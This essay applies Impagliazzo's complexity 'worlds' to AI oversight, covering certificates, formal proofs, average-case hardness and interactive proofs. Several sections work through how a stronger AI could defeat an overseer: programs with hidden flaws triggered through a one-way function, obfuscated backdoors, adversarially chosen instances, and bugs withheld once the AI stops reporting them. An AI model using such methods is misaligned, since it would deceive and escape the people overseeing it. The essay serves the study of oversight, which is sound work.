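# Complexity Assumptions and the Feasibility of AI Oversight

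## The five possible worlds and what an overseer needs from them

AI oversight means judging what an AI system produces so that people can correct the system or decline to rely on it. This is hardest when the system is better than its judges at the task they are judging. Researchers have proposed several ways for an overseer (a weaker but trusted person, program or small model) to supervise a stronger system. The overseer might check the AI's answers directly, make the AI prove them, or have two AIs argue against each other before a judge. The overseer might also look for watermarks in text, search a trained model for hidden behaviour, or try to explain the model from its weights, the numbers set by training.

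Most of these schemes depend on assumptions from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A typical assumption is that no fast algorithm exists for a certain problem, and nearly all the relevant assumptions are unproven. Some schemes fail if the problem is easy, because an AI could then forge whatever the overseer relies on, while others fail if it is hard, because the overseer then cannot find what someone has hidden.

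In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possible answers into five "worlds". He had cryptography and algorithm design in mind, but the worlds suit oversight just as well, because an overseer is sometimes in the position of a code-maker and sometimes in that of a code-breaker.

### Solving and checking

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of n symbols, n² or n³ steps count as efficient and 2ⁿ steps do not. By this definition n¹⁰⁰ steps are also efficient, though no computer could carry them out except on tiny inputs. The definition is still useful because it depends little on the type of computer.

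P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. Factoring shows the difference. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 gives 8,633, but recovering them by dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, while trial division on their product would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions. Faster methods of factoring exist, but no publicly known one for ordinary computers is efficient. Checking a proposed pair of factors, however, takes one multiplication.

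Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions. The answer to "Does 8,633 have a prime factor below 90?" is yes, and the number 89 is short evidence for it. Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem efficiently can check a solution by solving it again. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for all of NP.

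The class coNP is defined like NP, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have short checkable evidence. One example is whether a program behaves properly on every 1,000-bit input. A single bad input shows that it doesn't, but there may be no short evidence that it does, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs is infeasible. Many safety questions have this form, so coNP will matter to an overseer at least as much as NP.

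Nearly everyone believes that PSPACE is larger still. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. A typical problem is to decide whether the first player in a game can force a win, which means there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. A computer can decide this by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for each. It can also solve any problem in NP or coNP by reusing memory. The polynomial hierarchy lies between these classes and PSPACE. Its problems also alternate between "there is" and "for every", but the number of alternations stays fixed however large the input grows.

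### Typical inputs and one-way functions

All these classes concern the worst case. A problem is outside P if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, however rare. This isn't enough for someone designing a cryptosystem, who needs the problem to be hard for nearly every key, and it may not matter to someone who only encounters ordinary inputs. Both need to know how hard the problem is on average, which requires specifying a distribution over inputs.

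*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008), a survey of the field, focuses on samplable distributions. A distribution is samplable if some randomised algorithm, given a size n, stops within a fixed polynomial number of steps and outputs each string with exactly the probability that the distribution assigns to it. The restriction is mild, since arguably any distribution found in nature is samplable. It is also necessary, because there is a (very unnatural) distribution on which any algorithm that does well on average also does well in every case, so a theory that allowed all distributions would just be worst-case theory. A language model that turns random numbers into text is a sampler, so the theory covers its outputs.

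Leonid Levin's definition of "easy on average", introduced in the 1980s, requires harder inputs to be proportionally rarer. The chance of meeting an input that takes more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ, for some constant c above zero. Mean running time is a worse measure because a polynomial slowdown can make it exponential. For example, an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input except one, and 2ⁿ steps on that one, has a small mean, but squaring all its running times raises the mean to about 2ⁿ. Definitions also differ on whether the algorithm must always be right but may occasionally give up, or must always answer but may occasionally be wrong. The difference is large for an overseer, because a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" shows its user where to look harder, while one that sometimes passes a bad program gives no warning.

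A one-way function is the basic ingredient of cryptography. It is a function f that an efficient algorithm can compute and that no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. In symbols, for every efficient randomised algorithm A, every constant c and all large enough n,

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\, f\big(A(f(x))\big) = f(x) \,\big] < \frac{1}{n^{c}},$$

where x is a uniformly random string of n bits. The algorithm sees only f(x) and wins by producing any input with the same output, whether or not it is the original x. Multiplication is the usual candidate: let x encode two random primes of equal length and let f(x) be their product. The demand is a strong one. As Bogdanov and Trevisan note, it rules out even an algorithm that is fast on only the easiest one per cent of inputs.

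The assumptions can be ordered by strength. If one-way functions exist, then some NP problem is hard on average over a samplable distribution, which in turn implies that P differs from NP. Nobody knows how to prove either converse. Impagliazzo's worlds differ in how many of the assumptions hold.

### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

Impagliazzo explains how the worlds differ with a sequel to a well-known anecdote. A schoolmaster, whom he calls Professor Grouse, told his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss saw the answer at once. In the sequel, Grouse wants revenge and tries to humiliate Gauss in front of the class with a problem the boy cannot solve. Grouse must afterwards show the class an answer they can recognise as correct, so he can set only NP problems. Gauss gets a polynomial advantage in speed because he is a genius.

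In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something equivalent in practice is true. Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method the class would use to check his answer into a method of finding it. Computers can also find proofs in time roughly proportional to the proofs' length, and a program can take examples of an expert's work and return the simplest procedure that reproduces them. However, codes provide no security. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* explains that breaking a cipher is an NP problem, because one can check a supposed message by encrypting it again and comparing. Impagliazzo adds that no test based on information alone could distinguish one person or computer from another, since a learning algorithm could imitate any of them.

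Heuristica is the world where hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day, and a year to come up with one that Gauss could not solve in a month. Impagliazzo gives two reasons to doubt that this world is as good as Algorithmica in practice. The first is that effort compounds. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution suggests the next problem. Then posing each new problem takes three times as much total work as posing the one before, and after ten steps the work has grown by a factor of about 59,000.

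The other reason concerns engineers who want the smallest circuit that meets a specification. In Algorithmica, they would first obtain a fast algorithm for checking whether a circuit meets the specification (a coNP question, because one bad input is enough to show that a circuit fails), then use it to search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Heuristica, the checking algorithm works on most circuits, but the engineers need it to work on the minimal circuits that a long search produces, and it may fail on exactly those.

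Impagliazzo calls Pessiland "the worst of all possible worlds". In it, NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can easily pose problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either, so he fails to humiliate Gauss. Nor can Grouse get around this by choosing an answer first and writing a problem to fit it, because any procedure for doing so is a function from random bits to problems. Without one-way functions, Gauss can invert that function, recover suitable random bits, and read the answer from them.

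Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa (2026), in *Quantum Pessiland*, describe an artificial model of such a world, due to Hoeteck Wee. Everyone has access to an oracle, a source of answers that nobody can inspect, which holds a random one-to-one matching of keys to locks. Given a key and a lock, the oracle confirms or denies that they match, and it does nothing else. Finding the key to a random lock is hopeless. So is making a lock to fit a key, and hence nobody can set a puzzle and keep the solution. (A second oracle in the model solves every PSPACE problem, so that no hardness can creep in from elsewhere.)

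Pessiland's lack of one-way functions has one benefit. Impagliazzo reports that without them, there is a general method for learning what an unknown algorithm does by observing its inputs and outputs, as long as the inputs come from a samplable distribution. The method takes polynomial time on average.

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can finally give Gauss a problem that only Grouse can answer. He picks x, computes f(x) and asks Gauss for an input that produces it. In *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds*, a 2024 interview in Quanta Magazine, Impagliazzo distinguished problems from puzzles. The person who poses a problem may not know the answer, whereas a puzzle is a problem designed around a known answer. Minicrypt is the first of the five worlds with hard puzzles, and these make possible digital signatures, pseudorandom numbers, secret codes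 between people who have met beforehand, and proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true.

Cryptomania adds something Minicrypt lacks, a way for strangers to agree on a secret while others listen. There, Grouse and a favourite pupil could talk openly in class and settle on a problem that both can solve but Gauss cannot, even though he has heard every word. Grouse could even arrange for the whole class except Gauss to know the answer. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the world closest to our own, though he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

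Later researchers have added a sixth world, which Bitansky, Nishimaki and colleagues call Obfustopia in *From Cryptomania to Obfustopia Through Secret-Key Functional Encryption*. Its defining tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs. If two programs have equal size and give the same output on every input, no efficient reader of an obfuscated version can tell which of the two it came from. Grouse could give Gauss the full code of a working program, and Gauss would still not learn which version Grouse had started with.

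Obfuscation does not require a world with strong cryptography. It is possible even in Algorithmica, where one can replace any program with the first among the smallest programs that do the same thing, so that two programs with the same behaviour become the same text. In *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, Ilango and Lombardi recall an earlier theorem that if obfuscation is possible and satisfiability (the question whether some input makes a given circuit output 1) is hard in the worst case, then one-way functions exist. Obfuscation is therefore impossible in Heuristica and Pessiland, where satisfiability is hard in the worst case but one-way functions do not exist.

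Nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) still treats even a weaker form of ruling out Heuristica as an open goal.

### The AI in the teacher's place

In AI oversight, the AI takes Grouse's place and the overseer takes Gauss's. The AI hands over a proof, a program or a plan, and the overseer has to find out whether something is wrong with it. The analogy holds up well, but two of Grouse's circumstances change.

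An overseer is slower than the AI it checks, as Grouse was slower than his pupil. This makes little difference in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, because no efficient algorithm can reliably invert a one-way function, so whoever sets the puzzle doesn't need much computing power. It matters much more in Heuristica. Finding a hard case there takes about as much computation as solving it, and an AI developer may use many thousands of times as much computation for training as an overseer can use for inspection. The trained model is the product of a long search, like the engineers' minimal circuit, so a checker that works on nearly all programs is not guaranteed to work on it.

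Grouse also had to produce an answer at the end of the lesson, but an AI that only wants to get something past its overseer does not. A flaw that neither of them can find helps the AI as much as one it planted, so Pessiland is bad for an overseer as well as for Grouse.

Hardness, which has so far worked against the overseer, can also work against the AI. An overseer who signs approved instructions with a secret key relies on the AI being unable to forge the signature, and one who asks for a short certificate that a long computation was correct may rely on the AI being unable to construct a false one. Such methods assume that the AI, however capable, is still an efficient algorithm. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person would still meet this assumption, and longer keys can offset the extra speed, but a system that could solve NP-complete problems would not meet it. The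 table compares the two uses.

| World | What an AI could keep from an efficient overseer | What an overseer could use against an efficient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No flaw that has short checkable evidence | Physical controls only; the AI can forge any signature or code |
| Heuristica | Flaws in rare cases that took great effort to find | Little more than in Algorithmica |
| Pessiland | Flaws that the AI cannot find either | Hard questions, but without an answer key |
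| Minicrypt | Some secrets of its own making | Signatures, secret keys, pseudorandom marks |
| Cryptomania | Also secrets that it agrees on with another AI in open conversation | Also public-key encryption and joint computation on private data |
| Obfustopia | Also which of two equivalent programs it started from | Also programs that carry a secret key inside readable code |

In the table, the overseer's tools first appear in the same world as the AI's ways to hide, because both come from the same one-way functions. An overseer therefore cannot have secure signatures in a world where nothing can be hidden. But it can sometimes influence who picks the secret. A one-way function f is hard to invert, which favours the party that picks x over the party that sees only f(x). The AI is at a disadvantage if the overseer generates the signing key, and the overseer is at a disadvantage if an attacker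 chooses the trigger of a backdoor (an input that sets off hidden behaviour in a model).

The table omits PSPACE because the five worlds do not determine whether its problems are easy. Even in Algorithmica, where the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy, problems like the full-length game might still be too hard for an overseer.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, borrowed Impagliazzo's method for a keynote talk on 28 October 2025, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving's worlds differ in how adversarial alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, is, rather than in what is hard to compute. As with Impagliazzo's worlds, researchers can ask which research strategy each world would call for and which open questions would distinguish the worlds, without having to bet on one.

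### When two different things look the same

Many oversight problems require telling two sources apart, such as watermarked text from ordinary text or a tampered model from a clean one. A theorem from 1990 establishes when this can be impossible in principle for an efficient inspector.

Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, considers two samplable families of distributions, X and Y, with one member of each for every size n. They are statistically different if, for some constant c and all large n,

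$$\sum_{\alpha} \big|\Pr[X_n=\alpha]-\Pr[Y_n=\alpha]\big| > \frac{1}{n^{c}}.$$

An inspector with unlimited computing power could then tell them apart with a noticeable advantage over guessing. They are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient inspector can do so: for every efficient randomised test A, every c and all large n,

$$\big|\Pr[A(X_n)=1]-\Pr[A(Y_n)=1]\big| < \frac{1}{n^{c}}.$$

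The theorem is that pairs of samplable distributions that differ and yet look alike exist exactly when pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Other researchers had just shown that such generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. Together, these results mean that such pairs exist in Minicrypt and the worlds beyond it, but in no others.

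One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a generator stretches 100 bits to 200. It has only 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, so it can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the strings of length 200. An inspector with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost never mistake a random string for a generated one. An efficient inspector cannot tell the two apart, by the definition of a generator. The generator's output and the uniform distribution are therefore a pair of the required kind.

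For the other direction, Goldreich builds a pseudorandom generator from an arbitrary pair, X and Y. A source F draws a sample from X or Y by coin toss and attaches a label, 0 for X and 1 for Y. A second source, D, draws its samples the same way but attaches a random label, independent of the sample's origin. No efficient test separates F from D, because noticing a wrong label would require telling X from Y. Yet D contains more randomness, because in F the sample already determines the label, at least for someone with unlimited time, which makes the label largely redundant. (Goldreich first bundles many samples together so that this holds almost always.) F therefore appears to have more randomness than it does, a property called "false entropy". The generator takes many copies of F and scrambles them together with the leftover randomness of the seeds, which produces strings that look uniformly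 random but are longer than the seeds.

Nothing of this kind can exist in the lower three worlds, including Pessiland, because they have no one-way functions. A single program can run the sampler for X if the first bit of its input is 0 and the sampler for Y if it is 1, then print the result. In these worlds, an inspector can take a printed sample and recover a random choice among the inputs that could have produced it. If X and Y hardly overlap, the first bit of that input almost always identifies the right source.

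Suppose a developer makes clean models by one efficient process, an attacker makes altered ones by another, and the two kinds differ statistically. If no efficient inspection can tell them apart, one-way functions exist. An attacker who hides alterations this way is therefore using cryptography, knowingly or not, and could not do so in a world without one-way functions.

This result has conditions that matter in practice. The inspector who ran the program backwards needed the whole program, including the attacker's half. An overseer who has clean models but doesn't know how someone might have altered them lacks that program, and the theorem provides no test they can run. The equivalence is also limited to classical computers. Chen and colleagues point out that quantum cryptography can exist without one-way functions, and that almost all of it yields a quantum counterpart of Goldreich's pairs,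 in which two quantum states are efficient to prepare and statistically far apart, but no efficient quantum test can distinguish them.

Conversely, Minicrypt guarantees only that some pair of look-alikes exists, and the pair from the proof consists of random-looking strings. Whether ordinary and watermarked prose can form such a pair, or a clean network and a backdoored one, depends on whether someone can build a one-way function into the prose or the network without spoiling it.

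## Checking an answer directly

The simplest way to oversee a stronger AI is to check the answers it produces. How well this works depends on what the AI supplies with each answer. A certificate is evidence an efficient algorithm can check, such as the factor 89 for the claim that 8,633 is not prime. With a certificate, the check works in all of Impagliazzo's worlds. The definition of NP guarantees an efficient checking algorithm, so the overseer needs no assumption about hardness.

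It also doesn't matter how powerful or dishonest the AI is, because a false claim has no valid certificate to find. No amount of computing power would let it produce a factor showing that 97 is composite, because no whole number between 1 and 97 divides 97. In Algorithmica the AI could still forge any digital signature, because a valid signature exists for every message and only the difficulty of finding it protects the signer.

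### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can certify a very wide range of claims, but the proofs mathematicians publish are slow to check and easy to get wrong. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks every line of an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic, so the overseer has to trust the kernel but not the AI.

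This arrangement had an unusually large trial on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from an internal model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently nobody had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told him that the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

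Moshkovitz spent the following weeks working through the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the end of the month she was giving talks on it. Mathematicians had strong reasons to believe the theorem weeks before they could explain why it was true. Someone overseeing a much more capable AI might be in that position most of the time.

According to Quanta Magazine, only about a third of the October results came with formal proofs. The release also included partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but Aaronson notes that this result was retracted because of a sign error. The kernel rejects any derivation that depends on a wrong sign, so such a mistake can survive only if there is no formal proof or if the formal statement differs from the one in the paper. Human authors make such mistakes too. When the company Axiom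 Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor.

A certificate that counts as short in complexity theory can still be far too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the theorem that the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, while Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long.

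A person still has to read a small part of a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what to look for. A file might declare its own axioms, which are assumed rather than proved, or contain the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Both are easy to find with a search. It is harder to judge whether the statement in Lean is the one named in the title, because Lean gives no error when a file correctly proves the wrong theorem.

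### Proving that there is no flaw

An overseer often wants to know that no input crashes a program, or that no step in a plan causes harm. Claims like these, that no flaw exists, are coNP claims. A flaw is a certificate that the claim is false, but there is no obvious certificate that it is true.

No one knows whether every flawless program has a short proof that it is flawless. A formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is satisfiable if some setting of the variables makes it true. Any coNP claim translates efficiently into the claim that a certain formula is not satisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate of its unsatisfiability, then every true coNP claim would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists think NP and coNP differ. If they are right, then in any proof system an overseer adopts, some flawless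 programs have no short proof that they are flawless.

That conclusion concerns the worst case, and useful programs may be much easier to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The proofs cover 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input below 64 megabytes.

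There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so nobody could establish this by testing. The proofs are long but manageable. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is about 33 lines per instruction. Proofs of this length probably exist because the programmers had reasons to expect their code to work, and a proof can spell those reasons out. Sometimes the reasons were wrong, and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

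The proofs are about compiled code, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. They still depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and on a specification of what counts as a failure. The specifications were converted automatically from the existing fuzz tests, so the overseer does not have to accept Claude's own account of what each program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, caution that a checked proof holds only for its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells formal verification, and they think that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty will be choosing the right thing to prove.

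An overseer can refuse any program that lacks a certificate, even without knowing whether NP equals coNP. However, it will then also refuse good programs that nobody can prove are good.

### From deciding to finding

If P equals NP, the overseer can manage without certificates from the AI. It would have an efficient algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable, and although such an algorithm returns only yes or no, the overseer can use it to find a solution. Suppose that a program takes three input bits, x, y and z, and misbehaves exactly when the following formula is true (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not"):

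$$(x \lor y)\land(\lnot x \lor z)\land(\lnot x \lor \lnot z)\land(\lnot y \lor z).$$

The overseer first runs the algorithm on the whole formula and gets yes, so the program has a flaw. The overseer then sets x to true and runs the algorithm on what remains. The second and third brackets now require z to be both true and false, so the answer is no, and x must be false in any solution. This reduces the formula to y ∧ (¬y ∨ z). With y set to true, only z remains, and the answer is yes. A fourth run confirms that setting z to true satisfies every bracket, so the bad input is x false, y true and z true.

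The search took four runs to cover eight possible inputs, which is a small saving, but for a program with a 1,000-bit input, 1,001 runs would replace up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the first answer had been no, it would have proved that the program has no bad input. An overseer in Algorithmica could therefore find any flaw it can specify, however hard the AI had tried to hide it, provided the satisfiability algorithm is fast in practice as well as in theory. Specifying good behaviour is difficult in itself, however.

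### When the AI chooses the instances

Heuristica seems almost as good for an overseer who knows where its inputs come from. There, every samplable distribution of inputs has an efficient algorithm that does well on it, so the overseer can pick the right algorithm. But when an AI supplies the inputs, the AI determines the distribution and can change it after the overseer has settled on an algorithm.

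The overseer would like one algorithm that does well on all samplable distributions. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) prove that, unless P equals NP, every efficient deterministic algorithm for satisfiability has some samplable distribution on which it is wrong more than a sixth of the time for infinitely many input lengths. They prove a similar result for randomised algorithms, with an error rate above three per cent.

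The proof uses the overseer's algorithm, B, to find B's own mistakes. S is the search method from the three-variable example, run with B and trying both values of each variable. S can end in three ways. It may find a solution, which it checks. It may return no because B returned no for the original formula. Or it may get stuck because B returned yes for some formula but no for both the version with x true and the version with x false. In that case, at least one of B's three answers must be wrong.

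The claim "some formula of length n is satisfiable, but S does not find a solution to it" is an NP claim, because the formula and its solution serve as a certificate. Anyone can check the solution, then run S on the formula and see that it fails. An attacker can therefore translate the claim into a formula φ. If P differs from NP, S must fail for infinitely many lengths n, and φ is satisfiable for each of those lengths.

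The attacker runs S on φ. If S returns no, B is wrong about φ. If S gets stuck, the attacker has three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one. If S finds a solution, the solution encodes a satisfiable formula on which S fails. The attacker then runs S on that formula. This run cannot succeed, so it ends in one of the other two ways. In every case, the attacker obtains at most three formulas, at least one of which B gets wrong.

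To do this, the attacker has to know B and run it up to twice for each variable of φ, and φ is long because it describes whole runs of S. The attack therefore takes much more computation than a single check by the overseer, but only polynomially more. An AI that chooses what to submit and has more computing power than its overseer could carry it out. The overseer could switch to another algorithm that does well on the new distribution, since one always exists in Heuristica, but the AI could then attack that algorithm in the same way.

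Keeping the algorithm secret would stop this attack, but not all similar attacks. Gutfreund and colleagues also construct a single distribution that is hard for all efficient algorithms at once, assuming that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve NP either. Sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time. An AI with enough extra computing power could use it without knowing which algorithm the overseer uses.

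The theorem leaves the overseer one defence. Suppose "satisfiable" means that a program has a bad input. B's error may then be a false alarm, which only causes a good program to be rejected. An overseer who runs S also notices when it gets stuck, and can refuse the program. The dangerous error is reporting that a program has no bad input when it does, and the theorem does not guarantee that the attacker will find a program that causes this error. Under the stricter definition of "easy on average", in which an algorithm may give up but must never be wrong, an overseer in Heuristica could refuse every program on which the algorithm gives up. The AI could then not get bad programs accepted, though it could still get good ones rejected.

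### Is checking easier than producing?

Many hopes for AI oversight rest on the idea that verification is easier than generation, an informal analogue of P ≠ NP. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a sudoku and a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to build such a website, but a user can quickly see that it works. The sudoku fits the theory exactly, since the completed grid is a certificate. The website fits less well, because clicking through the pages shows that they work on the inputs one happens to try, but not that the site has no security hole.

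In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people expect checking to be easier than generating because they are thinking of NP problems, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

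Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that this compares an easy case of making something with a borderline case of checking it. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, making a twelve-inch pile is easy, and judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard. But a customer who receives the borderline pile can ask for a taller one, just as they can send back a program if they can't tell whether it halts.

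Wentworth thought this missed the source of the difficulty, which is that a checker has to handle every possible input while an adversary looks for one that fools it. Christiano answered that the overseer can apply the same principle again. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but in practice it is easy to confirm a correct report of one, and other AI systems can write the reports. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately unreadable code and at juries, whose unreliability he took as a sign that people cannot always follow a correct objection.

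Much of this disagreement disappears if we ask whether the producer supplies evidence with the answer. Anyone can multiply two 300-digit primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who receives only the product has no publicly known efficient way to confirm this property on an ordinary computer, so checking the number is harder than producing it. Checking becomes easy if the producer attaches the two primes, which a dishonest producer can't do if the number has three prime factors. Christiano's policy of sending back whatever is unclear works for the same reason, provided that the AI can do the job in a way that leaves evidence.

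Christiano is also right about flaws that consist of a bad input, because the input is a certificate that an overseer can check by running the program. Wentworth's doubts have more force where there is no agreed test of what counts as a flaw, as in a jury trial. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on the same asymmetry in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that judging a bug a language model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. But somebody still has to find each bug, and an overseer who fixes each reported bug and asks for the next never receives a certificate that none are left. When the model stops reporting bugs, it may have failed to find the remaining ones or withheld them. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter weaker than the model it screens is limited in what it can catch.

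### The verdict in each world

In Algorithmica, an overseer needs only direct checking to detect any flaw it can specify. NP equals coNP there, so the overseer can also confirm that the flaw is absent by running its own algorithm.

In Heuristica, the overseer can rely on its own search for flaws when the inputs come from a source that isn't trying to defeat it, such as ordinary human programmers. When a stronger AI picks the inputs, the overseer can rely on this search only if the search algorithm reports failure instead of making mistakes, and the overseer rejects every input for which it does so.

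In Pessiland, the AI does not need the extra computing power, because hard instances are easy to sample. By a theorem of average-case complexity, if NP is hard on average, then there is also an efficient way to sample true NP statements whose certificates nobody can efficiently find. An AI could therefore write programs that certainly contain a flaw, although neither the AI nor the overseer could say which input triggers it.

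In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the AI can also know the bad input. It can choose a secret x and write a program that misbehaves on any input that a one-way function f maps to f(x). The overseer can read the whole program, including the value f(x), and still have no efficient way to find a bad input. In Obfustopia, the AI may even be able to hide that the program contains such a test. In all three worlds, the overseer's best policy is to accept only programs that come with a proof that they never misbehave. Nobody has shown whether every safe program has a short proof in these worlds, because the existence of one-way functions is not known to settle whether NP equals coNP.

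## Making one AI prove its work

A safe program may have no short written proof of its safety, but an overseer who can ask questions may not need one. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier (here the overseer) questions a powerful, untrusted prover (here the AI) and then accepts or rejects its claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim (completeness), and no prover may be able to convince it of a false one, except with some small probability (soundness). The verifier has to choose its questions at random, because a prover that could predict them all could write out its answers in advance, and those answers would be a short written proof.

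### Arithmetic in place of logic

Suppose a program takes two bits, x and y, and misbehaves exactly when x ∧ ¬y ∧ (¬x ∨ y) is true. No input satisfies this formula, so the program is safe. We can confirm this by trying all four inputs, but a program that takes 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible inputs, which is too many to try.

An interactive proof gets around this by turning the formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The formula above turns into

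$$P(x,y)=x(1-y)\big(1-x(1-y)\big),$$

which equals 1 on every bad input and 0 on every good one. The AI claims that the four values of P add up to 0.

The AI first adds P(x, 0) and P(x, 1), keeping x as a variable, and sends the result, x − x². The overseer checks that the values of this polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0, then picks a random number for x, say 5. The polynomial equals −20 at x = 5, so the AI must now show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20. It sends P(5, y), which is 5(1 − y)(5y − 4). The overseer checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to −20, picks a random y, say 3, and gets −110. Finally, the overseer computes P(5, 3) without the AI's help, gets −110 again, and accepts.

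If the program had a bad input, the true total would be at least 1, and the AI would have to send a wrong polynomial to make it look like 0. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, so the wrong one almost certainly differs from the right one at the overseer's random number. The AI then has to defend another false claim with one fewer variable. This repeats until the overseer can check the last claim alone. To make the check reliable, both parties calculate modulo a prime larger than the number of possible inputs. If the program has 1,000 input bits and each appears at most ten times in the formula, a lying AI goes undetected with a probability below one in 2⁹⁸⁰.

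In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof, based on this technique, that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with an efficient verifier. An overseer could therefore check an AI's claim that the first player can force a win in a long game, without exploring the lines of play. The theorem needs no hardness assumption and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But an honest prover may need enormous power too. With 1,000 input bits, the AI would have to add up 2⁹⁹⁹ values of P to evaluate its first polynomial at one point.

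### Proofs that an AI can afford

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, in which the honest prover is efficient as well as the verifier. These proofs are for computations that the AI can actually run. The computation is written as a circuit, a network of simple logical gates arranged in layers. The AI runs the circuit and encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial. The same adding-up method then turns a claim about the output into a claim about one random point of the polynomial for the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the overseer already has.

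Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, state the cost for a circuit with S gates, D layers and an input of length n. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 2^(−σ), the overseer needs time proportional to

$$\sigma\,\big(n + D\cdot \mathrm{polylog}(S)\big),$$

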